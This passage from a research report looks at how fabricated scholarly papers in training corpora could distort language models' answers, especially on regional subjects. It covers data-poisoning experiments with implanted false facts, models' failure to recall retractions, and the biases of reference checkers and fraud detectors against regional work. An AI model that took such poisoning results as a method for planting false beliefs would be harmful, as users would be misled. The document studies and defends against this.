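|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 20 | 20,000 |
| Fabricated documents | 8 | 8 |
| Fabricated share of all documents on the subject | 40% | 0.04% |
| Genuine documents that address the claim | 3 | 4,998 |
| Fabricated share of documents that address the claim | 73% | 0.16% |

If the share of false text is what matters, the local subject is at greater risk than the painkiller. Based on the results of Churina and colleagues, a false share of 40% might lead a model to prefer the false answer on about a quarter of questions, and a share of 73% might do so on more. The painkiller's share, 0.16%, is far below any they tested. If the corpus missed six of the 12 genuine documents on the local subject, the fabricated share of all documents would rise from 40% to 57%.

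If the number of documents matters more, the two subjects look alike, because eight is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands needed in most experiments. A model might then learn almost nothing about the plant from either the fabricated papers or the genuine ones. If a user asked whether the plant was safe, the model would probably guess from what it had learned about similar plants. The answer would be unreliable, but the fabricated papers would not be the cause.

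In the *Layer of Truth* experiments, common facts shifted more than specialized ones, which also counts against the idea that obscure facts are easier to corrupt. This may be partly because a model starts with a stronger preference for the right answer to a familiar question, so that preference can drop further. The experiments also gave every fact the same exposure, while in a real corpus a specialized fact would have far fewer genuine documents supporting it.

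The difference between the two subjects shows much more directly in retrieval, because one fabricated paper can be enough to mislead a model that looks up documents. If a search tool returned five random documents on the subject, the chance that at least one was fabricated would be 95% for the plant and 0.2% for the painkiller. Real search tools rank results, which could raise or lower these chances depending on whether the fabricated papers match the question better than the genuine ones do.

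Models may also be more easily misled by false documents in smaller languages. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) reports that putting incorrect information in prompts sharply reduced accuracy on common-sense questions in languages with little training text, but hardly changed it in widely used languages. In the same study, after one pass of fine-tuning on new facts, GPT-4o-mini answered correctly about 40% of the time in English and 5% in Turkmen. Slow learning might protect a model from false Turkmen papers during training, but it would make genuine papers just as hard to learn from.

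Thin coverage can affect English-language medicine as well. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in the Pile, their training corpus, and their supplement lists the names of specific medications among the rarest. Most mentions of medical terms came from PubMed Central and PubMed abstracts, so a model may depend heavily on a few journal articles for some drugs.

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether fabricated papers distort answers about regional subjects more than answers about global ones. The bushfire experiment used a regional story but did not compare it with a better-known one. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes another partial test, in which researchers found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training corpora and trained models further on it. The models then became more favorable toward the Chinese government. But this one-sided journalism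 repeats its message far more often than a handful of fabricated papers could.

### Discredited work

A retraction should lead readers to stop relying on a paper, but a model trained on the paper may not reflect the retraction. In the test by Thelwall, three open models without web access wrongly classified 82% to 88% of the prominent retracted articles as not retracted. Journals had retracted every article at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the timing of the retractions alone can't explain the errors.

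All three models identified the same 14 articles as retracted, where chance would have produced about one shared article at most, so they had retained some information about the retractions. Their explanations for wrong answers often stated that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they seem to have searched the text they were given instead of drawing on what they had learned.

Models can recognize retracted articles when the text labels them as retracted. Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and models given the full text recognized the retractions in eight of nine attempts. But such labels would be rare in the training data of a model trained only on peS2o, because that collection doesn't mention most of the retractions.

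Models are also poor at spotting unsound papers by reading them. Thelwall tested whether the same three models could find clear errors in the methods of thousands of published articles, and all three flagged most of the articles. Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of the articles from every journal tested, which is too many to separate invented trials from sound ones. When Thelwall checked 30 of the articles, only two of the reported errors seemed plausible and serious.

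Another study helps explain why models' answers so rarely reflect retractions. For *Do large language models know basic facts about journal articles?* (2026), Thelwall gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021. It rarely named the right journal, usually got the year wrong and gave almost no correct information about the first author's affiliation. ChatGPT 4.1 identified the journal for only a small majority of the year's most cited papers. A model that does not connect an article with its journal probably doesn't connect it with criticism published elsewhere either.

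A model may say that a retracted vaccine study still stands and yet reject its conclusion, because thousands of later documents contradict it. Few later documents will contradict a fabricated study of a local plant, so a missed retraction probably does more harm on regional subjects. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) illustrates how claims persist with an answer from an open model, OLMo 3 7B, that did not reflect later corrections to the research, though a single example can't show how common this is.

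Further training on the truth may not fully repair the damage. In the capitals experiment, it restored the right answers to direct questions but did not correct the decisions that depended on those answers.

### No direct comparison

Nobody seems to have compared the answers of two models trained on the same corpus, one with fabricated scholarship included and one without. Alber and colleagues came closest in medicine, but they wrote the false articles themselves and concentrated them on chosen topics. Tian and Rizoiu ran the most careful comparison, using capitals, Facebook posts and a claim about anatomy.

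In their experiments, one model scored 8.0 points lower on a general knowledge exam after training on false statements about the spleen. A model trained on true statements about the spleen lost only 0.2 points less, so most of the loss came from the extra training itself. A fair test of fabricated scholarship would likewise have to compare a model trained on fabricated papers with one trained on genuine papers of similar length and subject. It would also need questions about those subjects, because a general exam would probably miss the effect.

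## Detecting fabrication without flagging genuine regional work

Researchers comparing models trained with and without fabricated scholarship, and journals trying to keep it out, must first find it. Software can look up a paper's references, compare its wording with that of known fakes, search for odd patterns among authors and journals, or estimate whether a chatbot wrote the text. These methods all catch some fabrication, but they also flag honest work, and authors who cite local publications or write in a second language are probably affected most.

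### Looking up references

A reference checker splits a reference list into entries and each entry into authors, title, journal, year and identifiers. It then searches databases for the title or identifier and scores how closely the best result resembles the entry. Xu and colleagues' program accepts a title that is more than 90% similar to a known one. Half of the references that language models produced scored 90% or lower, compared with 0.4% of references to real papers. When nothing matches, the program tries a web search and then uses a language model to read the entry again, in case the program extracted the title incorrectly.

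Mistakes can enter at any step of citation checking. *CiteAudit* (2026) reports that existing checkers often give wrong results when references depart from a clean, standard format. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a two-stage checker whose first stage sometimes accepted a reference because its link or arXiv number worked, even though the title and authors did not match the paper it led to.

The database may be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* compared references with the records of the ACM, a computing society that publishes the field's main conferences, and checked 828 apparent author mismatches by hand. In 229 of them, the printed reference was correct and the error was in the ACM's machine-readable copy.

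An invented reference can also gain a match online. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) audited four high-performance computing conferences and found one reference whose title appeared in no journal or proceedings but did appear on ResearchGate. Someone had uploaded an unfinished paper there, with empty figures, on the day of the conference's submission deadline.

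Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 104 references, 33 of which had serious faults. The most thorough, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 sound references and missed 15 faulty ones. It searches only three databases of computer science, physics and computational linguistics papers, so it would flag almost any genuine article on Indonesian law.

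Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ran a larger test in *HALLMARK* with 2,526 references, some real and some altered or invented. A program that only tests DOIs wrongly flagged 4.3% of the real references, the lowest rate among the tools, and a language model working from memory wrongly flagged 70.2%, the highest. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% when it worked from memory to 48% when it could search a database, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

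These results may overstate how well the tools work. Nearly all the real references were to papers at five large machine-learning conferences, and Kim and colleagues kept only those whose titles appeared in at least two databases. The test therefore contains almost no genuine work that is missing from the indexes, which is the kind a regional author is most likely to cite.

### Why most flags can be wrong

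Suppose an editor checks 100,000 references, of which 300 are fabricated. The checker finds every work in its databases and never accepts an invented one, but it will still flag every genuine work that the databases lack. All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Genuine references missing from the databases | Genuine references flagged | Fabricated references flagged | Fabricated share of flags |
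|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29,910 | 300 | 1% |
| 5% | 4,985 | 300 | 6% |
| 1.5% | 1,496 | 300 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 499 | 300 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 300 | 75% |

If a share *p* of references is fabricated and the databases lack a share *m* of the genuine ones, the share of flags that are correct is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*). When *p* is small, at least half the flags are correct only if *m* is no larger than about *p*. Here, that means the databases could lack no more than about three genuine works in every thousand. The share of correct flags also rises with the rate of fabrication. If 3% of references were fabricated and 5% of genuine ones were missing, 38% of flags would be correct.

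The 300 is close to the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central. Their audit also gives some idea of *m* in international collections, since 1.54% of references still had no match before the final Google Scholar search and most of these were presumably genuine.

Real checkers are less than perfect, so the measured error rates give worse results.

| Checker | Fabricated or faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Fabricated share of flags if 0.3% are fabricated |
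|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 0.6% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 0.6% |
| DOI lookup alone | 22% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 91% | 15% | 1.7% |
| Database program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99% | 3.7% | 7.4% |

The last combination performed best, but Kim and colleagues developed the database program alongside their benchmark and treat its score as an upper bound. The RefChecker and HalluCiteChecker rows are based on only 104 references from three documents.

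When people checked the references flagged in audits, the share of correct flags varied widely. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 30 fabricated references among 464 candidates, or 6%. Of the references that Xu and colleagues' program flagged, reviewers judged 29% invalid, while 51% were real works that turned up after a longer search and 19% were websites, code and other non-academic sources. The tool that Bienz and colleagues used left five to ten references per paper for a person to check. They found 38 nonexistent references in 353 papers, so probably no more than one or two flags in a hundred were right.

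### What the indexes lack

OpenAlex, the largest open index, is much broader than its commercial rivals. According to *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals*, a register run by the international ISSN centre listed 62,701 active open-access titles in May 2024, of which OpenAlex held 34,217, Scopus 7,351 and Web of Science 6,157. In *Presence and visibility of local journals*, Di Césare and Robinson-Garcia (2026) sorted more than 75,000 journals in OpenAlex into local and global ones and found that Scopus and Web of Science represent most local journals poorly, whatever the journals' field, language or access policy.

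The most detailed measurement for a single language is for Chinese. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, searched OpenAlex for the 1,987 journals on a respected national list and found 734, or 37%. Coverage was 70% for biology, 15% for politics and law, and 8% for literature. For those 734 journals, OpenAlex had 24% of the articles that the Chinese database Wanfang lists. If the missing journals published about as many articles as the others, OpenAlex holds about a tenth of the articles from the full list.

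OpenAlex's coverage of Chinese research is especially poor for recent work. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, found that between 2003 and 2011 about 60–70% of OpenAlex's records from China came from CNKI, the country's largest bibliographic database. By 2016 that share was close to zero, possibly because CNKI restricted access from abroad. Language models also invent recent references more often. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the invented share rose from 28% of references dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025. But a checker that treated recent references as more suspect would also flag more genuine Chinese articles, because OpenAlex is most likely to lack the recent ones.

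Indonesia seems to be in a better position. It ranked among the ten countries with the most 2022 publications in OpenAlex, but not in other databases. A checker that uses OpenAlex may therefore work much better on Indonesian references than on Chinese ones, though no study appears to have tested this.

The available figures for Crossref don't cover works missing from it. *Evaluating Multilingual Metadata Quality in Crossref* (2025) found that 84.5% of sampled records were in English only. Another 12.4% included at least one other language, most often German, French or Portuguese.

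These figures overstate how many references a checker would miss, because authors cite well-known work more than obscure work, and most regional articles also cite international literature. Pradier and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the references in Indonesian-language articles go to Indonesian publications. If an index held half of those, about one reference in eight would still be missing. If 0.3% of references were also fabricated, about 2% of the flagged references would actually be fabrications.

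### Works that the index holds under another name

A checker can miss a work that is in the database because libraries and authors convert non-Latin scripts into Latin letters by different rules. One Russian surname can appear as Shcherbakov or Ščerbakov, which differ by four changes in eleven letters and so are only 64% similar. Journal names vary in the same way. Zhang and colleagues searched for 20 missing Chinese journals under several forms of their titles and found none, mainly because OpenAlex records Chinese journal names in irregular pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese.

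Translation changes a title even more. OpenAlex takes some Chinese articles from a Japanese platform that may list the same article under both an English and a Japanese title. A citation that uses the Chinese title, or an independent translation of it, may match neither. Lowering the similarity threshold would help little and would let through fabricated titles that differ from a real one by a word or two, a type that Kim and colleagues include among the hardest to detect.

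Checkers that compare authors can also wrongly flag references to Chinese papers, because many of the records that OpenAlex took from CNKI list only the first author. Among the records that Zhang and colleagues could match to Wanfang, only 40% had the right number of authors. If a record lists only the first of four authors, a correct reference would appear to include three invented names.

Identifiers are less helpful than in English-language biomedicine. OpenAlex lists a DOI for only 27% of its Chinese articles. Chinese journals register DOIs through two national agencies, so a search of Crossref alone would miss them, and unlike Crossref, these agencies do not offer open bulk access to their records. Many journals also print a DOI before activating it, and a genuine DOI does not resolve until it is activated.

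Errors in language labels make this harder to study. In OpenAlex, 92% of the Chinese-journal articles with a language label were labelled English. Zheng and colleagues sampled CNKI articles with that label and found that 99% were in Chinese. They also found many mislabelled papers from Indonesia, but few from France or South Korea. A researcher who used these labels to compare a checker's false alarms in English and Chinese would count Chinese papers as English.

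### Learning the language of fraud

A title checker will pass a paper-mill article whose references are all real, so several teams have trained classifiers on the wording of retracted articles. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers retracted as paper-mill products and 2,202 papers they presumed genuine. The classifier scores each sentence for its resemblance to paper-mill text and averages the scores.

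Scancar and colleagues' screening tool classified 91% of test papers correctly. They then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them (9.9%) overall, and 36% of the papers from Chinese institutions. They describe a flag as the result of a statistical screen, not a finding of misconduct.

The classifier's 91% accuracy is compatible with very different amounts of fraud. Half of the test papers came from paper mills, so the figure is the average of the share of mill papers the classifier catches and the share of genuine papers it clears. If both shares were 91%, the classifier would flag 9.9% of the cancer literature even if mills had produced only about 1% of it, and about 10% of flags would be right. If it caught 86% of mill papers and cleared 96% of genuine ones, mills would have produced about 7% of the literature, and 62% of flags would be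 right. The team set the threshold to limit false alarms, so the higher estimate is probably closer, at least for papers like those in the test.

The papers in the test may not resemble ordinary papers from poorer institutions. A third of the presumed genuine papers came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and another third from four prominent journals, including *Cell*. To keep the classifier from treating Chinese authors' English as a sign of fraud, the team added 600 highly cited Taiwanese papers and 101 papers by researchers at Chinese institutions, all from the same four journals. These additions include nothing comparable to an honest, unremarkable study from a provincial Chinese hospital. The 36% could therefore reflect both real paper-mill activity, which is well documented in Chinese medicine, and false positives caused by the lack of modest Chinese research among the genuine examples.

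Bless, Waldis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct*, trained similar classifiers on retracted papers from many fields. Their best model had an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of fakes caught, of 0.93 for paper-mill articles and 0.80 for articles with falsified data, which leaves fewer traces in the wording. In computer science, retracted papers overused phrases such as "becoming more and more" and "developed rapidly", and retracted papers in general repeated words more often. Honest authors writing in a second language may well do both. The comparison papers were the most cited articles in each field and year, so this study too compared fraud with prominent work.

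In *Retractions Revisited*, Markowitz (2026) used a stricter comparison, pairing each of 800 fraudulent papers with a genuine one from the same journal and year. A classifier using more than 100 measures of word use was right 71.6% of the time and correctly identified only 68% of genuine papers. The best alternative was right 75.6% of the time. Accuracy probably fell from 91% partly because Markowitz studied invented and altered data, which Bless and colleagues also found harder to detect. Matching the papers probably also lowered accuracy, because the classifier could no longer score well by recognizing the style of a famous journal.

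If 3% of articles were fabricated, an estimate that Scancar and colleagues cite for paper-mill articles in biology and medicine, about 7% of the articles flagged by Markowitz's classifier, which is 71.6% accurate, would be fabricated. These classifiers would be of little use for articles in Indonesian or Kazakh. Scancar and colleagues excluded abstracts that weren't in English, and a classifier for Indonesian would have to be trained on retracted Indonesian articles, which may be scarce.

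### Patterns among authors and journals

Other detectors ignore the wording and examine who wrote, submitted or published a paper. Guillaume Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener searches 130 million papers every week for nine kinds of clue. GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research* adds that a tool at the publisher Wiley flags up to one submission in seven. That rate is of little use for measuring fraud unless Wiley also reports how many flagged papers turn out to be fake.

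A clue that a paper is fabricated is weaker the more often honest authors share it. The email domains that Abalkina and Kleiner linked to the Tanu.pro paper mill are fairly strong evidence, because few honest authors have a reason to use them. Private email addresses and names such as Elena Vasquez are weaker evidence, because many honest people have them.

Daniel Acuña of the University of Colorado Boulder and colleagues built a detector that examines a journal's website, its editors' affiliations and its citation patterns. Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect 'predatory' journals* reports that they trained it on 12,869 journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals and 2,536 that the directory had removed for questionable practices. The detector then flagged 1,437 of 15,191 other journals. The researchers judged that 1,092 of those flags (76%) were correct, and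 that the detector had missed about 1,780 questionable journals, so it caught only 38% of them. Its precision is much better than a reference checker's, partly because nearly a fifth of the journals were questionable, while perhaps three references in a thousand are fabricated.

One of the detector's signals is a last author who has a low h-index, a measure based on how often others cite a person's papers, and who often cites their own work. This signal could work against regional journals, because an honest specialist in a field with a few dozen researchers in one country may fit both criteria. Gaps in citation data would exaggerate the pattern. Zhou, Liang and Acuna (2026) found in *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* that open databases held no references for 57% of articles from the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries) that fell below the median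 for institutional prestige and journal impact. Citations in those articles do not count towards anyone's h-index, and investigators cannot use them to find groups of authors who trade citations.

Combining clues helps if they are independent. In the illustrative 100,000 references, the odds that any one is fabricated are about 1 to 332. If the databases lack 5% of genuine works, a missing title multiplies those odds by 20, for a probability of about 6%. A further independent clue that is ten times as common among fabricated references as among genuine ones would raise it to 38%. For a regional author, however, the clues often share an innocent cause. A university that cannot afford Crossref membership may also lack staff email accounts, a modern journal site and indexed journals. A detector that counted each of these as separate evidence would keep raising its estimate of the probability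 that an honest author's references are fabricated.

### Why AI-written text is a different question

Detectors of AI-written text usually examine how predictable the wording is or compare it with known chatbot output. At best they can show that a model produced a passage. Badalova and Mayr note that such detectors do not check whether references exist. Bienz and colleagues give the example of a researcher who runs a valid experiment, writes accurate notes, has a model turn them into prose and checks the result. A detector could correctly flag that paper as machine-written even though the experiment is sound.

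In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 87.2% of researchers used AI tools in their work. Suppose that 3% of papers are fabricated, and that all fabricators and half of honest authors use a chatbot to write. A perfect detector of AI text would flag 51.5% of the papers, and about 6% of those would be fabricated. However, Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in papers with more signs of AI writing, so these signs have some value for choosing which reference lists to check first.

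The detectors also often mistake second-language writers' work for AI text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of them AI-written, while they classified essays by American schoolchildren almost perfectly. Most of the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words. The error rate fell to about 12% when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, so an honest author could lower the risk of being flagged by using AI.

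The 61% figure comes from short essays and detectors that are now several years old, so it should not be applied to current products or to journal articles. Newer detectors may have largely fixed the problem in English, but that doesn't show that they work in Kazakh or Indonesian. In any language, they detect chatbot use rather than fabrication, so they could still flag an honest author who used a chatbot to improve a text.

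### Local catalogues and human review

People who believe that fabrication is easy to contain can reasonably reply that a flag only has to start an inquiry, and that a person with the right catalogue can clear most genuine works. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, worked roughly this way in 2026. According to Kim and colleagues, it ran an automated checker with a significant false-alarm rate but rejected only papers with confirmed fabrications.

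Checking national indexes and library catalogues could make flagging much more precise. Suppose a national index held nine in ten of the genuine works missing in the 5% case. The missing share would fall to 0.5%, and precision would rise from 6% to 38%. If library catalogues held nine in ten of the rest, about 50 genuine references would remain beside the 300 fabricated ones, and precision would reach 86%.

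Some national indexes have this kind of coverage. Zhang and colleagues matched 90% of OpenAlex's Chinese articles to Wanfang using combinations of DOI, title, ISSN, year and issue, compared with 18% using DOIs alone. But one team member worked for Wanfang and had access to its full database, which an editor in Kyiv or Jakarta does not have.

Coverage elsewhere is less complete. *By linking national scholarly infrastructures we can better understand the impact* (Donner, Stahlschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the Armenian Science Citation Index, which covers 72 of the country's 125 local journals. If an index held that share of the missing works, precision in the 5% case would rise only to about 12%. Georgia has bilingual databases, which could help with translated titles. Donner and colleagues propose a network through which OpenAlex could collect records from such national sources,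 as SciELO already does in part for Latin America, Spain and Portugal. They list coordination, incompatible formats and duplicate records as the obstacles.

Human review is practical for one journal but not for a training corpus. If papers have 30 references each, the 100,000 references come from about 3,300 papers. Even with 5% of genuine works missing, an editor would face fewer than two flags per paper and could ask the author for a scan or a library record. Xu and colleagues' reviewers each handled about 160 flags in a month, and at that pace one person would need 33 months to clear all 5,285. A corpus of 10 million such papers would produce about 16 million flags.

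Reviewers can also be wrong about works they cannot find. Xu and colleagues describe a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips that appears only as a citation in Google Scholar. They thought such citations might refer to internal or restricted documents, but still counted it as a ghost citation. *Testing Our Foundations* uses a stricter rule that is fairer to regional work. Besides being impossible to find, a reference must contain something demonstrably false, such as an impossible page range. A reviewer who opens the cited issue and finds a different article on those pages has evidence that does not depend on OpenAlex's coverage. The rule will miss some invented references that give few details, and it requires access to the issue.

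Software could apply a similar distinction. Kim and colleagues' database program leaves 14% of entries unclassified, and that seems the right result for a genuine thesis that no database lists. Of the tools Badalova and Mayr tested, Hallucinator can report a reference as "not found", while CheckIfExist can label one "suspicious", and a hurried editor may read those labels very differently.

Opening the source can also reveal that a real article does not support the claim it is cited for. Checks of titles and identifiers cannot catch this, and *HALLMARK* excludes such cases because detecting them requires the full text. Many regional articles are available only in print or as scanned pages, so software may have no text to compare with the claim. A librarian who fetches the volume to confirm that an article exists can also read the cited page.

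## Filtering, provenance and checks for automated research

Detecting a fabrication helps only if somebody acts on it. Editors can stop an invented reference before publication, and corpus builders can leave out a fabricated paper or reduce its influence. Developers can try to remove a claim from a trained model, and research tools can check their sources each time they answer. Acting early leaves fewer copies to correct, but an editor who wrongly rejects a regional paper keeps it from later readers and models.

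### Checking references before peer review

According to CIDRAP, Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers check references automatically before peer review. Some publishers already do this. Frontiers, an open-access publisher, told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about 5% of manuscripts for possible reference problems, some of which turn out to be false alarms.

People still have to check the flags. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts. The reviewers in the audit by Xu and colleagues each checked about 160 flags in a month. At that pace, 9,000 flags would take about 56 person-months. ICLR's chairs did not say how many manuscripts they rejected for invented references, so the tool's precision is unknown.

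A faculty journal has less of this work to do, but fewer people to do it. Suppose a journal receives 100 manuscripts a year with 30 references each. If databases lack 5% of the genuine works cited, the editors will have to clear about 150 false alarms, which is roughly a month's work for one person. If databases lack 30%, they will have to clear about 900. Asking authors to supply the flagged sources would reduce the time this takes.

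Tay lists several free checkers that run on an editor's own computer, so the software need not cost much. Crossref also plans to lower and remove DOI registration fees in January 2027, according to the title of a post (Crossref, 2026). That could lead more small journals to register their articles, which would make the articles easier to check.

Publishers differ in how they respond to invented references in submissions. JCOM, a science communication journal, has one of the strictest rules, which it describes as necessary to protect the record rather than punitive.

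| Publisher or journal | Response to an invented reference in a submission |
|---|---|
| JCOM | Rejects or withdraws the manuscript, or retracts it if already published |
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Taylor & Francis | Returns it to the author; usually rejects it if the problem is more than small |
| Sage | Rejects it, or asks for a revision if the conclusions stand and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
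| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |

Editors can also be stricter than their publisher. The co-editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, a Taylor & Francis journal, does not let authors resubmit such papers.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv does not send papers out for peer review, so it relies partly on penalties. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. The examples in 404 Media include invented references and remarks left in the text by a chatbot. Dietterich argues that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper".

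Software flags suspect submissions, and readers can report papers that are already online. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can later ask for reinstatement. Some must then submit peer-reviewed papers, usually three, before arXiv lifts the restriction. Tay describes a stricter rule, under which a peer-reviewed venue must accept every later submission first.

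Zhao and colleagues estimated that arXiv gained 3,353 invented references in August 2025. If each affected paper had an average of 1.5 invented references and four authors, full enforcement of the ban would mean suspending nearly 9,000 authors for that month's papers alone, because arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible. Even if the estimate is several times too high, arXiv will probably catch only some of these authors. Times Higher Education reported this doubt under the headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. The ban could still work by frightening authors into checking their references, but no published audit has compared reference lists before and after it.

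arXiv has also tried to limit the volume of submissions, which had doubled in two years, according to Gault (2026). Since 1 October 2026, each author may submit only two papers a month, reports the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026). But Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) counted 42,000 new papers that month. A cap on each author does little when most of the growth comes from people who post one or two papers.

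The ban may be harder on smaller academic systems. arXiv lets a collaboration of thousands identify and punish the member who posted a bad paper, but a team of three at a provincial university has no such protection. Authors who must return through peer review also need a "reputable journal or conference", and a good national journal might not count if moderators judged reputation by Scopus coverage.

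### Whether one invented reference warrants retraction

A correction replaces the bad reference and leaves the findings standing, while a retraction tells readers not to rely on the paper. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former medical editors, favour retraction, arguing that authors accept responsibility for a paper's entire content. They also expect retractions to make other authors check their references.

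The bioethicist David Resnik told Retraction Watch that the decision to retract a paper depends on the role the citation plays in supporting the results. Topaz agrees, and would retract one if invented references are central to its conclusions but correct it if one or two are incidental.

The two rules would produce very different numbers of retractions. The *Lancet* audit flagged 2,810 papers, and Bauchner and Rivara's rule would retract all of them that a person confirmed. Only 246 had three or more invented references. Topaz's rule would probably retract a number much closer to 246 than to 2,810, but 246 is a poor estimate because a single invented reference can support a paper's main argument. Publishers would also need to check each case by hand, because the software's precision is 91% and retracting on its flags alone could remove perhaps 250 papers whose references were genuine.

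Much of the disagreement is about how much an invented reference should reduce trust in the rest of the paper. Dietterich treats it as a reason to distrust everything, while Topaz thinks many cases are honest mistakes. There are examples to support both views. The wildlife disease researchers could supply their genuine sources, but the bowel surgery article's author supplied two replacement lists, and most of the first could not be verified. Chris Graf of Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had documented how an error arose, for example in a translation tool, and had shown that the rest of the paper was reliable. Graf added that these references more often reflect wider problems. Nobody seems to have asked a random sample of affected authors for their data, which would show which kind of case is more common.

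Bauchner and Rivara's argument about deterrence is weaker than it looks while publishers act so rarely. At the time of the audit, publishers had corrected or retracted fewer than 2% of the affected papers, so authors had little reason to fear retraction. Frequent corrections might deter authors more than rare retractions.

Resnik's rule has a weakness too, because authors can always call a bad reference incidental. Kim Eggleton, who runs research integrity at IOP Publishing, writes that every author IOP questions claims to have been careless (Eggleton (2026), in *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here’s how we’re tackling it*). Renee Hoch of the publisher PLOS told Retraction Watch that misconduct requires intent, which is for the author's institution to judge. Leaving that judgment to the institution may not help where the university gains from each publication.

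The Committee on Publication Ethics revised its retraction guidelines in 2025. Grounds for retraction include unverifiable authorship, paper-mill fraud and undisclosed use of AI (Library Learning Space, 2025). An invented reference might therefore justify retraction if it exposes one of these problems, but the guidelines leave editors much room to disagree.

An editor can make Resnik's rule harder to abuse by asking which source the author read, opening it, and checking that it supports the sentence. If there is no source, the editor should remove the claim, and retract the paper if its conclusion depends on that claim. This takes editors more time than automatic retraction but seems a better rule, especially for small literatures, where a retracted article may have been the only study of a local disease or dialect.

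Editors can also notify the people whose names appear on invented references. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the six scholars a retracted article had falsely cited. Scholars who know about a false entry can warn readers, as the people named as authors on the reference with 43 citations did on social media.

### Removing retracted papers from a corpus

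Removing retracted papers is the easiest filter for a corpus builder to apply. Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and publishes it for free. The database lists the retracted papers' DOIs and the dates and reasons for retraction. The builder converts the DOIs in the corpus to a standard form, looks each one up and removes the matching papers. A second search by title and year finds retracted papers whose DOIs are missing from the corpus. The database has tens of thousands of entries, so an ordinary computer can compare it with 40 million papers.

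A filter of this kind could have removed about 12,200 papers from peS2o. It does little harm to genuine regional scholarship, because it deletes only papers that a journal has withdrawn. For the same reason, it will miss almost all fabricated papers in journals that rarely retract anything or issue no DOIs.

Builders also need to repeat the search before each training run. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* uses papers from Dolma, an open training corpus, that journals retracted after 2024. A filter applied when Dolma was built could not have caught these papers because they had not yet been retracted.

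Deleting a retracted paper from training data also removes the information that somebody found it unsound. A dataset builder could instead keep the paper and put the retraction notice at the top. Thelwall found that models usually recognize a retraction when the text they are given is labelled, but it is unclear whether they would learn about the retraction from labelled training text.

### Excluding journals or giving them less weight

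Filtering out whole journals can remove fabricated papers that nobody has retracted. Christos Petrou, who analyses the publishing industry, calculated that 34 journals accounted for 51% of all retractions in 2022. A dataset builder could exclude the affected years of such journals, and use the web addresses in Abalkina's list to exclude hijacked journals, while keeping most regional scholarship. Admitting only journals in Scopus would discard far more genuine work.

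Developers can give suspect documents less weight instead of deleting them. For example, a model might train on most of the corpus four times but on a suspect document only once, giving that document a quarter of the usual weight. Developers already vary how often models train on each source, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

In a hypothetical country's corpus of 10,000 articles, 500 are fabricated. A filter flags 400 of the fabricated articles and 30% of the genuine ones, because their journals are unindexed and have no DOIs. It flags all 20 articles on a local medicinal plant, eight of which are fabricated. In the table, an article with a weight of one quarter counts as a quarter of an article.

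| | No filter | Exclude flagged articles | Give flagged articles a quarter weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine articles | 9,500 | 6,650 | 7,363 |
| Fabricated articles | 500 | 100 | 200 |
| Fabricated share | 5% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Genuine articles on the plant | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Fabricated articles on the plant | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Fabricated share on the plant | 40% | None left | 40% |

Excluding all 20 articles gives the cleaner corpus, but the model learns nothing about the plant. Lowering their weight keeps some information about it but does not improve the ratio of true to false claims, because the filter applies the same reduction to every article.

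Giving documents lower weight may also come closer to excluding them than the table suggests. In the experiments with implanted false facts, one document per fact had little effect and 100 had much more. A model trained on a quarter as many repetitions of a rare fact may not learn it at all. This would reduce the influence of both fabricated and genuine articles.

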